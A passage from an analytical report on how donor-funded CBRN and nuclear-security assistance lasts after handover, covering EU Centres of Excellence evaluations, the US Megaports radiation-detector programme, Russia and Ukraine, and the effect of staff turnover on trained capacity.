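Nearly all the finished projects came from the first group. That group's projects had an average budget of about EUR 650,000, often shared among many countries, and Trapp describes much of their work as raising awareness, building networks and sharing good practice. The later projects had budgets nearly five times as large and offered more practical training and equipment, but only two of the 20 that the regions had proposed were due to finish before the audit ended. The auditors could therefore learn very little about what happens after a larger, region-led project closes.

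The lack of provision for lasting results is better evidence, because auditors can check a project's plans while it is still running. It is also easy to explain. A government spends very little when it requests a project that the EU pays for, so the request does not show that the government will pay the recurrent costs later. The officials who make the request usually do not control the national budget. *The EU CBRN Centres of Excellence* (Lequarré, 2026) includes a diagram of a typical national team, with eight ministries and services, from health to customs, but no finance ministry.

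MediPIET, a project the Commission itself proposed, had a clearer path to further funding than most of the regions' requests. It trains specialists around the Mediterranean to investigate disease outbreaks, and the Commission had budgeted EUR 6.8 million for it in two phases. By 2018, officials were discussing whether the EU's budget for neighbouring countries could fund it from 2020. That would have kept the training going, but still with EU money.

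The European Commission's *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* (2025) reviewed eight of the programme's projects from 2015 to 2023. The evaluators held more than 75 interviews and made 11 field missions between May 2024 and February 2025, so unlike the earlier desk-based evaluators, they could look at results on the ground. They found that the demand-driven model had strengthened national ownership, and that results lasted best where countries had built them into national systems and budgets. Staff turnover, the difficulty of maintaining equipment and the failure to make training part of regular curricula made results less durable.

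These findings suggest that local choice helps but is not enough. A ministry that asked for a course has a reason to value it and may be more willing to fund it, but funding it requires a separate budget decision, which the evaluators wanted projects to plan for earlier. The evaluation cannot show how much difference local choice made, because its eight subjects, such as border control, forensics and chemical waste, seem to match projects that the regions had proposed. A fair test would compare these projects with donor-led ones of similar size and age in the same countries, which no published evaluation of the programme does.

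The evaluators also found that continuity often depended on the national focal point, who may be a single overburdened official. Where the national action plan was weak, project teams had to use international standards to decide what was needed. Coordination with other donors was uneven, which suggests that Georgia's experience had not become the norm.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The programme has continued to grow, and the EU Global Threats programme's *EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence* reports 63 partner countries. It still describes participation as voluntary and based on needs. The Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments now runs the programme with money from Global Europe, the EU's main fund for external action. At a meeting on biological threats in April 2026, Lequarré, who works for that service, reported 115 projects and EUR 180 million spent on capacity-building.

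That total is less than EUR 3 million per country since 2010. Trapp had warned that the programme's budget was far too small for deep capacity-building in so many countries, and argued that larger EU funds should take over and build on its results. Without that money, admitting more countries leaves less for each, including for follow-up after a project closes.

The project cycle has changed in ways that address some of the auditors' criticisms. In Lequarré's account, countries now assess their CBRN risks as well as their needs before writing a national plan, and each region combines its members' priorities in a regional action plan before proposing projects. Regional plans did not exist in 2017. Further work has focused on chemical risks alone, including a project on chemical safety and security in the Middle East that Łukasiewicz-IPO dates to 2023–2025.

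Recipients can still start a project themselves. The Brussels Times' *Western Balkans train for toxic materials crises under EU-backed programme* describes training for investigators, prosecutors, judges and laboratory staff that began with a request from Bosnia and Herzegovina's judicial council. Courses and exercises ran in three countries from November 2025 to March 2026, and the organisers prepared 17 national trainers to teach follow-up courses. Using local trainers costs less than flying in experts, but someone must still release the trainers from their normal work and pay for the courses.

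The EU CBRN Centres of Excellence programme presents its network as a source of sustainability in a project document, because each government appoints its own focal point and national team. Many of these teams have existed for years, and officials who know one another can cooperate without a project. In March 2018, after a theft of radioactive material in Burkina Faso, the country's focal point immediately contacted the focal point in Mali to discuss what to do at the border. But the network also depends on outside support. In 2018 the auditors found that EU-funded experts were helping to run national team meetings in a number of countries, and warned that this was not sustainable in the long term. The EU Global Threats programme has since funded another project of this kind, number 94, which provides technical support to all eight regional secretariats.

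## What happens at handover and when a donor cuts its budget

The US Megaports Initiative shows handover more closely than the EU's desk-based evaluations do, because the United States set a handover date for almost every port and then proposed cutting the budget by 85 per cent before most of those dates arrived. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, started the initiative in 2003. It put radiation detectors in foreign seaports and trained local customs officers to use them, hoping they would scan as many containers as possible for smuggled nuclear or radioactive material, whatever the containers' destination.

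The fullest account is *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. GAO studied NNSA's plans and spending and visited eight ports in Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Panama and Spain. It chose the ports for features such as size, cost and risk ranking, and warns that its observations there do not generalise to other ports. This warning does not apply to the audit's programme-wide figures on budgets, rankings and dates.

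### How NNSA chose the ports

NNSA scored 1,100 foreign seaports by how attractive each would be to someone smuggling nuclear material. The volume of containers that its equipment could scan counted for 75 per cent of the score. The other 25 per cent reflected the threat, including the capabilities of local terrorist groups, the amount of nuclear material in the country and how freely criminals could operate there. NNSA then consulted the State Department about diplomatic concerns.

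Of the 45 ports that NNSA had finished or was about to finish in 2012, 18 ranked outside its top 100. Some governments with high-ranking ports had refused to take part. NNSA accepted lower-ranking ports if the country offered to share the cost or asked to join, or if NNSA could test a new scanning method there. It had also agreed to equip every port in the Container Security Initiative, a separate US programme that posts customs officers abroad to pick out suspicious US-bound containers.

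GAO's list of ports suggests that this agreement explains most of the 18. Twelve belonged to the Container Security Initiative, and another four were in Mexico, which helped pay for all four. NNSA therefore departed from its ranking mainly to serve another American priority, and secondarily where a country was willing to help pay. This is a mild form of donor steering, since the countries had all agreed to take part, but the ranking alone would not have revealed it.

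NNSA also had equipment that it could not find a port for. It owned 44 spectroscopic monitors, which can identify a radioactive material as well as detect it. The US Department of Homeland Security had given it 32 of these after cancelling its own programme when the monitors did poorly in rigorous tests. By February 2012, NNSA had placed only 16 of the 44. It had also bought four mobile scanners for about USD 18 million. Two stood idle, one because a port in Taiwan had changed its layout and the other because Homeland Security did not want it. Storing unused equipment cost about USD 1.3 million a year. The OPCW made the same mistake on a far smaller scale with its seven stored detector kits.

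### Three years of support, or more

At each port, NNSA's work had three phases. In the engagement phase, it agreed with the host government on who would do what and, if possible, on sharing the cost. In the implementation phase, it surveyed the port, trained officials, hired a contractor, installed the equipment and drafted a plan for handover. In the sustainability phase, it paid for maintenance, gave further training and sent staff to check that the detectors were properly calibrated and in use. After about three years, it transferred the equipment, its operation and all the costs to the host country, which could still call an NNSA help desk for technical advice.

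The host country took on the daily work of checking alarms as well as the monitors themselves. Lorries usually drive their containers between two large fixed monitors, which sound an alarm if they detect radiation but cannot identify its source. Bananas, fertiliser and ceramic tiles can set them off, so a customs officer has to compare the alarm with the shipping papers and decide whether to send the container for a second scan with a more precise instrument. By the end of 2011, NNSA had trained 2,559 foreign officials in these tasks.

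The support phase often lasted much longer than three years. The table covers the 12 ports that opened before 2008. Dates after October 2012 are NNSA's plans at that time.

| Port | Opened | Handover | Years | Recorded reason for a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, Netherlands | Apr 2004 | Oct 2007 | 3.5 | |
| Piraeus, Greece | Aug 2004 | Oct 2007 | 3.2 | |
| Colombo, Sri Lanka | Jan 2006 | Apr 2013 | 7.3 | Extra monitor and an upgrade |
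| Algeciras, Spain | Mar 2006 | Dec 2010 (main monitors) | 4.8 | |
| Singapore | Apr 2006 | Jun 2012 | 6.2 | |
| Freeport, Bahamas | Jun 2006 | Sep 2014 | 8.3 | Trial of a prototype scanner |
| Manila, Philippines | Feb 2007 | Sep 2014 | 7.6 | |
| Antwerp, Belgium | Apr 2007 | Jan 2010 | 2.8 | |
| Puerto Cortés, Honduras | Apr 2007 | Sep 2012 | 5.4 | Political turmoil |
| Laem Chabang, Thailand | May 2007 | Apr 2014 | 6.9 | Early faults and a Thai request |
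| Qasim, Pakistan | Oct 2007 | No date | | Part of a separate US scanning pilot |
| Southampton, UK | Oct 2007 | Closed Jun 2010 | | |

Only Rotterdam, Piraeus and Antwerp kept roughly to the three-year schedule, and all three are in EU countries. Several of the delays had technical causes, so a long support period does not prove that a country could not pay. Because of the delays, few ports had been handed over by the time of the audit. By NNSA's dates, the agency had fully handed over nine of its 42 completed ports by the end of August 2012 and had closed one more. The audit is therefore better evidence of how well countries were prepared for handover than of what they did afterwards.

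### The budget proposal of 2012

By December 2011, NNSA had spent about USD 850 million on Megaports. It had planned to equip 100 ports by 2018, at a further cost of USD 1.26 billion. The Obama administration's 2013 budget proposal would have cut the programme's funding from USD 132.7 million to USD 19.6 million in a single year and ended its expansion. A sister programme, which equipped land borders and airports mainly in Russia and eastern Europe, would have lost 44 per cent of its funding.

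Before Congress voted, NNSA suspended talks in 17 countries and cancelled planned deployments in five others, although arrangements with two of these countries were imminent. The programme's former manager told GAO that cancelling activities would affect the agency's credibility. NNSA did more to protect countries that already had detectors. It normally paid for maintenance one year at a time, but for some ports it bought contracts up to three years in advance so that it could keep its commitments. These contracts postponed the host countries' recurrent costs but did not reduce them.

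Staff at the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, gave several reasons for the cut. NNSA had already equipped many of the most important ports, so each new one would add less. Smugglers could shield their material or avoid ports with detectors. NNSA could not easily monitor how sovereign countries used the equipment after handover, and it measured its progress mainly by the number of ports it had equipped. The staff were comparing 21 nonproliferation programmes under a spending cap, and they gave priority to those that directly secured or removed nuclear material.

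Two of these reasons concern missing evidence rather than poor results. GAO thought the lack of meaningful performance measures may have contributed to the proposed cut. NNSA had not checked what became of the detectors after handover, which made it harder to defend funding for ports that still needed support.

The House Appropriations Committee backed the proposal, but its Senate counterpart objected that the money would not even sustain the existing systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, the president signed a law in March 2013 that kept energy and water accounts at their 2012 level for the rest of the year, with some exceptions and subject to automatic spending cuts. Miller (2013), testifying for NNSA a month earlier, estimated that these cuts could take about 7.7 per cent of the agency's resources for the year, or over 13 per cent of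 what it had for the remaining seven months. These figures cover whole accounts or the whole agency, so they do not show how much Megaports received, but Congress had not simply enacted the president's energy budget.

The administration narrowed the programme anyway. After a White House-led review, completed by August 2013, NNSA would choose ports more selectively and emphasise mobile detectors over fixed ones, according to Nextgov's *To Counter Nuclear Smuggling, Officials Look to Mobile Detection Technology* (2013). Nonproliferation funding overall also remained tight. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 9* reported that the 2015 budget request proposed cutting all four of NNSA's largest nonproliferation accounts. The 2016 request was USD 299 million higher, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that it included USD 234 million for a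 programme moved from elsewhere in NNSA's budget. Without that transfer, the increase was about USD 65 million.

NNSA continued to work with the ports it had equipped. It merged Megaports into a programme called Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence, which the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists as one of three parts of NNSA's work on securing nuclear material worldwide. According to follow-up notes to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, in October 2012, the month the audit came out, NNSA finished its plan for supporting countries after handover. It also began to count the sites and ports that partner countries were sustaining, and used this measure from 2014 to 2016. That comes closer to measuring durability, but the notes do not give the results. NNSA never found a port for the two idle mobile scanners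 and used them as spare parts for scanners in use, which suggests that some recipients still relied on NNSA for parts.

### Three causes of decline

GAO found signs of three problems that can each cause a detector to fall out of use: the host country cannot pay to run it, the people at the port do not want to use it, and the donor stops checking.

Officials in the Dominican Republic and Panama were worried about paying for operation and maintenance after handover. The concern was immediate because NNSA was due to hand over three of the ports there in late 2011. NNSA expected Bangladesh, Djibouti and Kenya to need help beyond the usual three years, while Sri Lanka and Colombia had asked for extensions. All five countries the auditors visited had trouble recruiting, keeping or paying staff for the detectors. At one Caribbean port, American customs officers in the next room periodically heard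 alarms go unanswered for several hours to a week. The monitors there were working, so a maintenance contract would not have solved the problem. The country later hired a new officer to lead the work and more staff to operate the equipment.

In Panama, terminal operators' lack of interest limited the use of working equipment. NNSA had spent USD 16.5 million on four ports there, but Panamanian customs officials said that they scanned less than 1 per cent of containers. The officials supported the programme, but the companies that ran two of the terminals saw no economic benefit in it and refused to scan more. About 85 per cent of the containers were changing ships, and these are hard to scan because they stay in port only briefly and terminals have little space for the monitors. NNSA planned to send a mobile scanner to one terminal, but as of March 2012 the operator had not agreed to take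 it because it feared delays.

NNSA objected to GAO's description of Panama as not fully participating. It said it had agreed to scan only the containers that American officers selected as a first step, and that these would naturally be a small share. This explains the low starting point, but not why the operators refused to go further. Customs officials warned that a radiological incident at the Panama Canal would take years to clean up and cause economic chaos worldwide. But the operators' reluctance is understandable, because their terminals would bear the cost of delays every day and receive only a small part of the benefit of preventing an incident.

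In other ports, customs officers used the main monitors but seldom followed up on alarms. The day before the auditors visited one port, officers there had sent one of 17 containers that triggered an alarm for a second scan. At another port, they rescanned two or three of the roughly 200 containers that triggered alarms each day. American ports check all containers that set off alarms. The foreign officers relied on shipping papers to identify harmless cargo, as NNSA had trained them to do, and rescanning every container would have slowed trade. But a senior employee of a global terminal company told the auditors that exporters can very easily lie about what a container holds.

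While NNSA was supporting a port, its staff visited regularly and an American laboratory analysed scanning data every month. After handover, NNSA had no systematic way of checking on the port, although it had described oversight of the equipment as "critical" in its programme plan, partly as a safeguard against corruption. NNSA ended operations at Southampton in 2010 but still counted it among its 42 completed ports. In its 2011 plan, it estimated that customs scanned between 5 and 20 per cent of containers at the four Panamanian ports, well above the officials' own figure.

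These problems need different remedies. The national budget can pay for spare parts and salaries, but getting a terminal company to accept delays would take a government order, unless the scanner did not hold up traffic. Donor follow-up solves neither problem directly, but it can show which one a port has. The employee of the global terminal company thought interest mattered most. He expected some countries to stop scanning if the initiative ended, because they would no longer have a diplomatic or economic reason to continue. He said his company was already looking into the cost of removing the equipment. Because the company itself wanted to avoid delays, his account is weak evidence of what governments would do.

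### Recipients with their own reasons and bargaining power

NNSA gave Rotterdam four monitors, and the Dutch government later replaced them with more than 40 at its own expense so that it could scan all imports and exports. The United States contributed only USD 4.3 million in the Netherlands. NNSA's programme plan attributes the expansion to the success of the original project. But the Dutch also had their own reasons to scan and could afford the monitors, so Rotterdam is weak evidence for what a poorer country would do.

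Detectors can also find contaminated goods, which gives a customs service a reason to keep scanning even if it never meets a nuclear smuggler. Spanish customs used theirs to intercept improperly discarded medical isotopes, and Jamaican officers found contaminated scrap metal. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Belgian officers stopped 15 contaminated containers from Japan. Spain then bought scanning equipment for six more ports. According to NNSA, 13 countries had reported about 155 interceptions of radioactive material, and 19 had bought equipment of their own or expressed interest in doing so.

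Eight countries also contributed an estimated USD 44 million towards 15 ports, on which NNSA spent USD 168 million. Mexico gave the most, about USD 19 million, and appears to have paid more than NNSA at two of its four ports. According to the programme plan, countries that share the cost feel more ownership. This is plausible, but GAO could not verify the contribution estimates, and the countries most willing to contribute might have kept scanning anyway.

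China had far more bargaining power than most recipients. Twelve of its ports were in NNSA's top 100, but it agreed to detectors at only one, Shanghai. It scanned exports but not imports, insisted on Chinese monitors and withheld its scanning data, saying they contained proprietary trade information. NNSA had to pay for tests of the Chinese equipment, for which it budgeted USD 180,000. NNSA officials believed that certification through these tests would give the manufacturer an advantage on the world market. China's recorded contribution to the port was USD 256,000.

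GAO took these terms as signs of weak commitment. NNSA disagreed, arguing that locally made equipment can be easier to sustain and that China had agreed to share information about any smuggled material it found. NNSA also credited China with USD 20 million for a customs training centre. NNSA officials admitted the figure was a rough estimate, and GAO replied that the centre was not part of Megaports.

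China's terms may well have improved the equipment's chances of lasting, because a country that can repair its own monitors does not depend on American spare parts. However, without the scanning data, the United States had no consistent way to tell whether China was using the equipment. Terms that make a recipient more independent and its equipment more durable can therefore also leave the donor less certain that the equipment is in use.

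Other countries could also slow the programme. Pakistan, a high priority for nonproliferation, had still not agreed to a second port after six years of talks. Another government broke off negotiations when American forces killed one of its citizens in Iraq, and nine months later the two sides had to start again. But countries that wanted detectors could do little to make NNSA continue after the budget proposal.

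### Russia ends the cooperation

Support for Russian nuclear security ended because of a political decision by the recipient. From the early 1990s, the US Department of Energy spent more than USD 1 billion to protect Russian plutonium and highly enriched uranium, paying for fences, cameras, databases for tracking the material, and training. The United States was gradually transferring responsibility to Russia and expected to keep helping until January 2018. But in December 2014, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in response to American sanctions over Ukraine.

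GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found that NNSA had completed many but not all of its projects at the 25 Russian sites it was supporting. American staff estimated that one site had completed 90 per cent of its projects and others less. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, NNSA had committed USD 1 million to move a building for guards so that they could respond faster, and USD 300,000 to update security software. Russia withdrew before signing either contract.

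NNSA had prepared more carefully for handover in Russia than at the ports. Its teams periodically rated each site on seven elements of sustainability, which covered such things as whether the site had its own training plan and a supply of spare parts, and whether managers knew what the system cost to run. GAO compared the ratings in its 2010 review with the last ones, most of which dated from 2012 to 2014, and found that the number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half. But many sites still had some low ratings, and funding was among the six most common concerns in the teams' final documents. Some cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years were already obsolete.

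After 2014, the Americans lost almost all access to the sites and could not check how well these ratings had predicted what happened. Some people GAO interviewed thought Russia was paying enough for security, while others doubted that it had replaced the American money. One expert said that sites with their own income, for example from selling medical isotopes, were better able to pay. Nongovernmental experts thought the sites had probably kept up their defences against intruders but were probably not guarding adequately against theft by their own employees. The Russian government refused to let GAO interview its officials. The durability of the American investment is therefore unknown.

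American law has also made it hard to resume support. Since the 2015 fiscal year, Congress has largely barred NNSA from funding new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but by early 2020 none had done so, and Congress had narrowed the grounds for a waiver to urgent nuclear threats. People familiar with the programme told GAO that Russia would probably insist on an equal partnership in future cooperation and would not want to be seen taking American money. Yet Russian sites often could not afford even the travel or meeting costs of training, so the United States might still have to pay a larger share.

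### Planning a handover in wartime Ukraine

In Ukraine, NNSA had to plan for handover while the need for its help was growing. Its main nuclear security programme there spent between USD 14 million and USD 27 million a year from 2017 to 2022 and put radiation detectors at about 90 official border points. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Congress gave NNSA another USD 161.3 million to respond.

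GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) describes some handovers that had already taken place. By August 2024, NNSA had equipped and trained 19 Ukrainian teams to collect forensic evidence after a nuclear incident, and Ukraine was expanding this group without direct American help. A Ukrainian partner was adding NNSA's emergency training to its standard curricula. In November 2024, Ukraine took over managing data from radiation sensors, with 30 three-year user licences. If the system still requires licences after that, somebody will have to pay to renew them in about 2027.

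For larger projects, NNSA had dates or conditions for handover but no formal plans. It intended to hand over the border detectors in 2028. Ukraine would take over a network of remote sensors and the protection of sites with radioactive material once the war ended or security stabilised. NNSA officials said they could not predict how long the war would last or what Ukraine could afford. Under martial law, they were also working with different agencies from those that would have these duties in peacetime. These are good reasons to leave a date open, but GAO answered that NNSA could adapt a written plan as conditions changed, and that the Ukrainian agencies would still learn from it what they had to prepare for.

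NNSA's offices used different questions to assess whether Ukrainian partners were ready for handover. The radioactive sources office asked whether each site had someone in charge of budget planning and whether it was already paying costs that NNSA used to cover. The border detector office used five questions on procedures, operation, training, maintenance and evaluation. None covered who was paying, so a border agency could pass on all five while depending entirely on American money.

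Some nuclear assistance to Ukraine continued after the United States suspended foreign aid in January 2025. In February, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission committed the last USD 213,000 of its emergency funding for Ukraine to regulatory training. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) receives its money through the energy budget rather than the foreign aid budget, so its work is weak evidence of how the cuts affected State Department nonproliferation programmes.

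An update to GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) reports that in September 2025 NNSA completed formal handover plans for both programmes working on nuclear security in Ukraine. The plans set out the timetable and costs of each project and what the Ukrainian partners must do. They also explain how NNSA will check that the partners meet these requirements, which it had not done systematically at the ports. The border detectors will be an early test of whether NNSA follows through, because the checks will matter most after 2028, when Ukraine is due to have taken over the costs.

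## Why trained staff leave and what their departure costs

A country may lose a capacity while donor money is still arriving, because trained staff can leave at any time. A port may still have its radiation monitor after the customs officer who knows how to use it has left. Handover agreements usually set a date for transferring equipment, but nobody can predict when the officer will leave.

### How officials leave

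Many departures are a normal part of a civil service. Governments rotate officials every few years, especially in foreign ministries, so a trade ministry's only specialist on chemical weapons may be moved to work on tariffs. After an election, a new minister may replace senior staff or reorganise the department. Other officials retire or leave for another job. A chemist who can interpret mass spectra can often earn more in a pharmaceutical company, and international organisations want people who already know the treaty.

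Offices get varying amounts of warning before trained staff leave. An office knows about a retirement years ahead and can appoint a successor to learn the job alongside the person retiring. A resignation may come with a month's notice. A change of government is worse, because it can remove both an official and the deputy who was meant to take over.

Training can itself lead people to change jobs. An OPCW staff evaluation of the Associate Programme and the laboratory courses of 2015 to 2018 found that many participants had taken on more active roles and later won promotion (OPCW 2019). Others could not apply what they had learned, for instance because they had no working equipment or no money. A chemist in that position cannot use the training even if they stay, which gives them a good reason to look for another job.

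The OPCW, the 1540 Committee and the IAEA do not appear to have published turnover rates for the officials they train, so the evidence is testimony. In the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the Secretariat listed "frequent staff turnover" and poor knowledge management among the reasons states are slow to pass laws, along with low political priority, weak coordination between ministries and a shortage of technical expertise. It gave no figures. The evaluators of the EU's centres and GAO's auditors at the ports also reported problems with turnover or retention. These separate complaints make it likely that the problem is real, but they don't establish whether one trained official in ten leaves each year or one in three.

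### A simple model

The difference matters a great deal, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a share *q* of trained staff leaves each year and that *h* people are newly trained. Next year's stock of trained staff is then:

stock next year = (1 − *q*) × stock this year + *h*

The stock of trained staff levels off at *h*/*q*, where arrivals equal departures, whatever the starting number. If a donor trains ten people in one year and then closes the project, the stock rises for a while, but with *h* back at zero it eventually falls to zero. Training is therefore a recurrent cost, like calibration.

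The annual turnover rate of 25 per cent used here is purely an assumption. It is equivalent to an average stay of about four years. At that rate, ten trained people become 7.5 after one year, 5.6 after two and 4.2 after three if nobody trains replacements. A lone expert has a 58 per cent chance of leaving within three years (1 − 0.75³). For a team of three whose members leave independently, the chance that all three leave in that time is 0.58³, or 19 per cent. The table shows the same calculations for a lower and a higher rate.

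| | 10% leave each year | 25% leave each year | 40% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining from ten after three years | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Chance that a lone expert has left | 27% | 58% | 78% |
| Chance that a team of three has lost everyone | 2% | 19% | 48% |
| New trainees needed each year to keep three | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

Assuming that staff leave independently of one another may make teams look safer than they are. If a new government removes everyone in the office, a team of three offers little more protection than one person. The chance of leaving also changes from year to year under a fixed rotation, where nobody goes for three years and then everyone who arrived together leaves together. Rotation is easier to plan for, provided the office staggers its appointments.

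### Small offices and too many focal points

In the model, turnover does the most harm to national authorities with only one or two staff, which many states have. These offices cannot spread the risk across a larger staff, and they often have nobody to cover the work while a post is vacant. Courses do not change this much, because each state gets few places. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) describes a four-day course on resolution 1540 and trade controls, held in India in February 2026 for just over 20 officials from nine countries, or a little more than two per country. With 25 per cent annual turnover, there is a one-in-three chance that two officials trained together will both have left three years later.

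Donors add to the load on these few officials. A government may have a contact point for the Biological Weapons Convention and another on the 1540 Committee's list, as well as its CWC national authority and its focal point for the EU centres. At a seminar at the African Union in Addis Ababa in December 2016, speakers from various international bodies described similar and sometimes overlapping programmes, and called for a focal point in each country. Arms Control Law's *Non-proliferation assistance* (2016), one speaker's account of the day, records mixed views on whether this mattered. Some speakers saw no great problem, because each programme dealt with a different subject and so with a different ministry.

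That is a fair answer for a large government, but in a small one the same person may be the focal point for every programme and receive all the questionnaires, invitations and requests for reports. Choosing that person is also awkward because, as one participant at the seminar pointed out, a very senior official is hard to reach and a junior one has little influence over what the government does.

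Gahlaut (2019), in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation*, draws on 12 years of training and outreach with more than 2,000 officials from about 60 countries. She writes that when several donors run similar projects in one country, agencies find it hard to decide whom to send to all the courses. Officials joke about colleagues who have become "professional attendees". If one of them attends five courses, donors may report five people trained, although the country has gained only one trained official. When that person leaves, the country loses the training from all five courses.

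Arms Control Law recommends that donors insist on a single focal point that brings together all the relevant departments. This would reduce duplicate requests, but it would improve continuity only if the focal point were an office with a deputy and shared files. If it were one person, continuity would depend even more on whether that person stayed.

Naming a contact also achieves little if the role has no real duties. In 2016 the Security Council encouraged states to give the 1540 Committee a point of contact, and urged the committee to keep training these contacts. The Stimson Center's *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)* (2022) called them an under-utilised resource and argued for defining their responsibilities. The list of contacts could at least help to measure turnover. The committee announces changes as governments report them, as it did for Türkiye in December 2025, so comparing old and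 new versions of the list would show roughly how often the names change. Some governments will report a change late or not at all, which would make the rate look too low.

### Assistance that fails while the staff are still there

Keeping every trained official would not fix a badly designed project. Recipient agencies have complained to Gahlaut most often about inflexible models. After a donor helps a country pass a trade control law, officials have to write the detailed rules, such as which agencies review a licence application. They would like several options, because each one requires a different bargain between ministries, but contractors often present one standard design and cannot answer follow-up questions about it.

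Donors and recipients also misread each other. Contractors need visible milestones to persuade their funders to continue, and recipients can take the resulting pressure as arrogance or as a threat to withdraw the money. Donors feel unappreciated by recipients, and Gahlaut finds that this often happens where recipients have had no way to comment on the contractor's performance.

Training may also go to the wrong people. Foreign ministries often control access to foreign assistance, although other ministries may not trust them to understand domestic regulation. National coordinators for resolution 1540 often have no working links with the ministries that must enforce it. When the coordinator is a diplomat, the training goes to someone who is likely to rotate out soon and who could not have applied much of it anyway.

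Gahlaut argues that systems built for resolution 1540 will "wither away" unless governments can also use them for other licensing and enforcement. An officer who licenses ordinary chemicals and drug precursors practises every week. That officer is also much harder to reassign than a specialist who waits for a rare suspicious shipment, because traders will complain if the post is empty.

Her account is valuable because few people have spoken to so many of the officials involved. But it contains no count of failed projects, and she directs a trade control programme at the Stimson Center, which has its own approach to designing assistance. She also reports that officials sometimes raise legal objections to resolution 1540 to cover for inaction. Some of their complaints about donors may serve the same purpose.

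### One associate per state every five years

Even a large and popular course like the OPCW's Associate Programme trains few people from each state. Over about nine weeks, chemists and engineers study the Convention in The Hague, spend three weeks at the University of Surrey, where they practise on a model plant, and then work in pairs at a chemical company. The OPCW counted 639 participants from 124 states in 26 editions by September 2025, including 31 who were still on the course. That is an average of 0.2 people per state per edition. Because the course now runs about once a year, this amounts to roughly one person per state every five years.

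At 25 per cent turnover, the model gives a long-run stock of 0.2/0.25, or 0.8 associates per state, and at 10 per cent it gives two. A state therefore cannot rely on the Associate Programme alone to keep a trained person in post. These figures do not estimate a country's whole capacity, since the OPCW runs many other courses and many associates never worked for a national authority.

Places are also unevenly distributed. Of the 31 states in the 2025 edition, 16 had also sent somebody the year before, including Kenya, Sri Lanka and Uganda. Under the 25 per cent assumption, a state that gets a place every year would settle at four associates, and a state that gets one every ten years would settle at 0.4. Building a lasting team would require giving the same countries repeated places, which may look unfair. With about 30 places a year, the OPCW cannot do this for 124 states at once.

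The OPCW's totals are not exact. In October 2024, before the latest edition, it reported 643 alumni from 123 countries (OPCW, 2024), more than the total it published a year later. The difference hardly changes the average, but an organisation that tracked each graduate individually would be unlikely to publish such inconsistent totals.

### When the country keeps the skills

A country can still benefit from trained staff who leave its national authority. A chemist who joins a local chemical company may make its declarations more accurate, because she knows what the government has to report. If she is instead promoted within the ministry, the laboratory loses a chemist but may gain someone who will defend its budget. According to the OPCW, former associates often advise their national authorities on carrying out the Convention, and they can do so from a university or a company.

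Some functions, however, can be performed only by the person holding the post. A former official cannot sign a declaration, escort inspectors or order a search of a container. The office still needs a successor with legal authority, even if the predecessor is willing to answer questions by telephone.

When the OPCW hires a former associate, how much the associate's home country loses depends on how many trained people remain there. A country with 20 trained chemists will hardly notice the vacancy and may welcome having a national in The Hague. If the country had only one, the hire in effect undoes the OPCW's own assistance. The number of alumni the OPCW has hired would therefore be more informative if reported with the number of trained people left in each of their countries.

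The damage at home is most likely to appear in work that takes years and in work with deadlines, such as annual declarations. Of the 81 states with activities to declare for 2020, 66 sent at least part of their declaration on time and 15 sent nothing on time (OPCW 2021). Staff turnover could explain some of the delays, but so could slow companies or neglect. In an earlier round, none of the late states gave the Secretariat any further explanation (OPCW 2020). The Secretariat's response includes training the national authority's staff, so when turnover is the cause, the OPCW pays to train the same office again.

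Passing a law takes much longer than preparing a declaration, and the official who drafts a bill can easily leave before it passes. In the OPCW's 2023 review, 71 states still lacked a comprehensive implementing law. Of these, 61 had a draft, but only five had submitted it to parliament. The number of states whose laws covered all the initial measures was 122 in July 2018 and still 122 four years later. Staff turnover slows a bill down because a successor has to learn the treaty, find the file and win over the same ministries again. But a bill will also stall if the government does not care about it, whoever holds the post, and it is not possible to separate these causes using the figures above.

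### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for written records, though still modest. In 2020, the OPCW opened an online platform where states report on their laws and can compare each new report with their previous one. The OPCW says this has reduced inconsistencies, and it recommends the platform to states as an aid to institutional memory. Good records limit what is lost when an official leaves, because the successor can see what was reported to the OPCW, but they don't persuade staff to stay. They help less in laboratories, where a written procedure cannot replace experience in interpreting difficult samples.

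Training trainers could do more, because it lets a country produce its own replacements. If each trained person trains *r* others a year, the stock is multiplied by 1 − *q* + *r* every year. It does not shrink as long as *r* is at least as large as *q*. With 25 per cent turnover, each trained person would have to fully train one successor every four years, on average. The OPCW's instructor programme for protection against chemical attack has increased the number of qualified instructors, and some of them have helped to teach regional courses. The OPCW has not published how many successors the instructors have trained or how many instructors are still available.

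Trained staff commonly share their knowledge informally, which may help their colleagues but probably falls well short of preparing one of them to take over the job. In the OPCW's survey on chemical safety and security, 75 per cent of national authorities said they encouraged such sharing with briefings, follow-up discussions or similar help.

University courses would widen the pool from which offices recruit, and would keep doing so after a donor left if they became part of a regular degree. The evidence so far concerns students' interest rather than their careers. The OPCW's *Set of three introductory modules for universities* comes with a questionnaire for teachers about whether students have become more aware of the Convention and how likely some are to apply for jobs at the OPCW or another international organisation. A question about applications to national authorities would be more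 useful to those authorities.

No published OPCW or 1540 evaluation appears to have tested retention agreements, under which a trainee promises to stay for some years or repay the cost of the training. These agreements could delay resignations, but a trainee cannot refuse a transfer or stop a minister from closing the office. An agreement would work better if the employer also signed it and promised to keep the trainee in a relevant post or appoint a successor before moving her. Even then, a donor could do little to enforce it once the project had closed.

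### What surveys and alumni networks could measure

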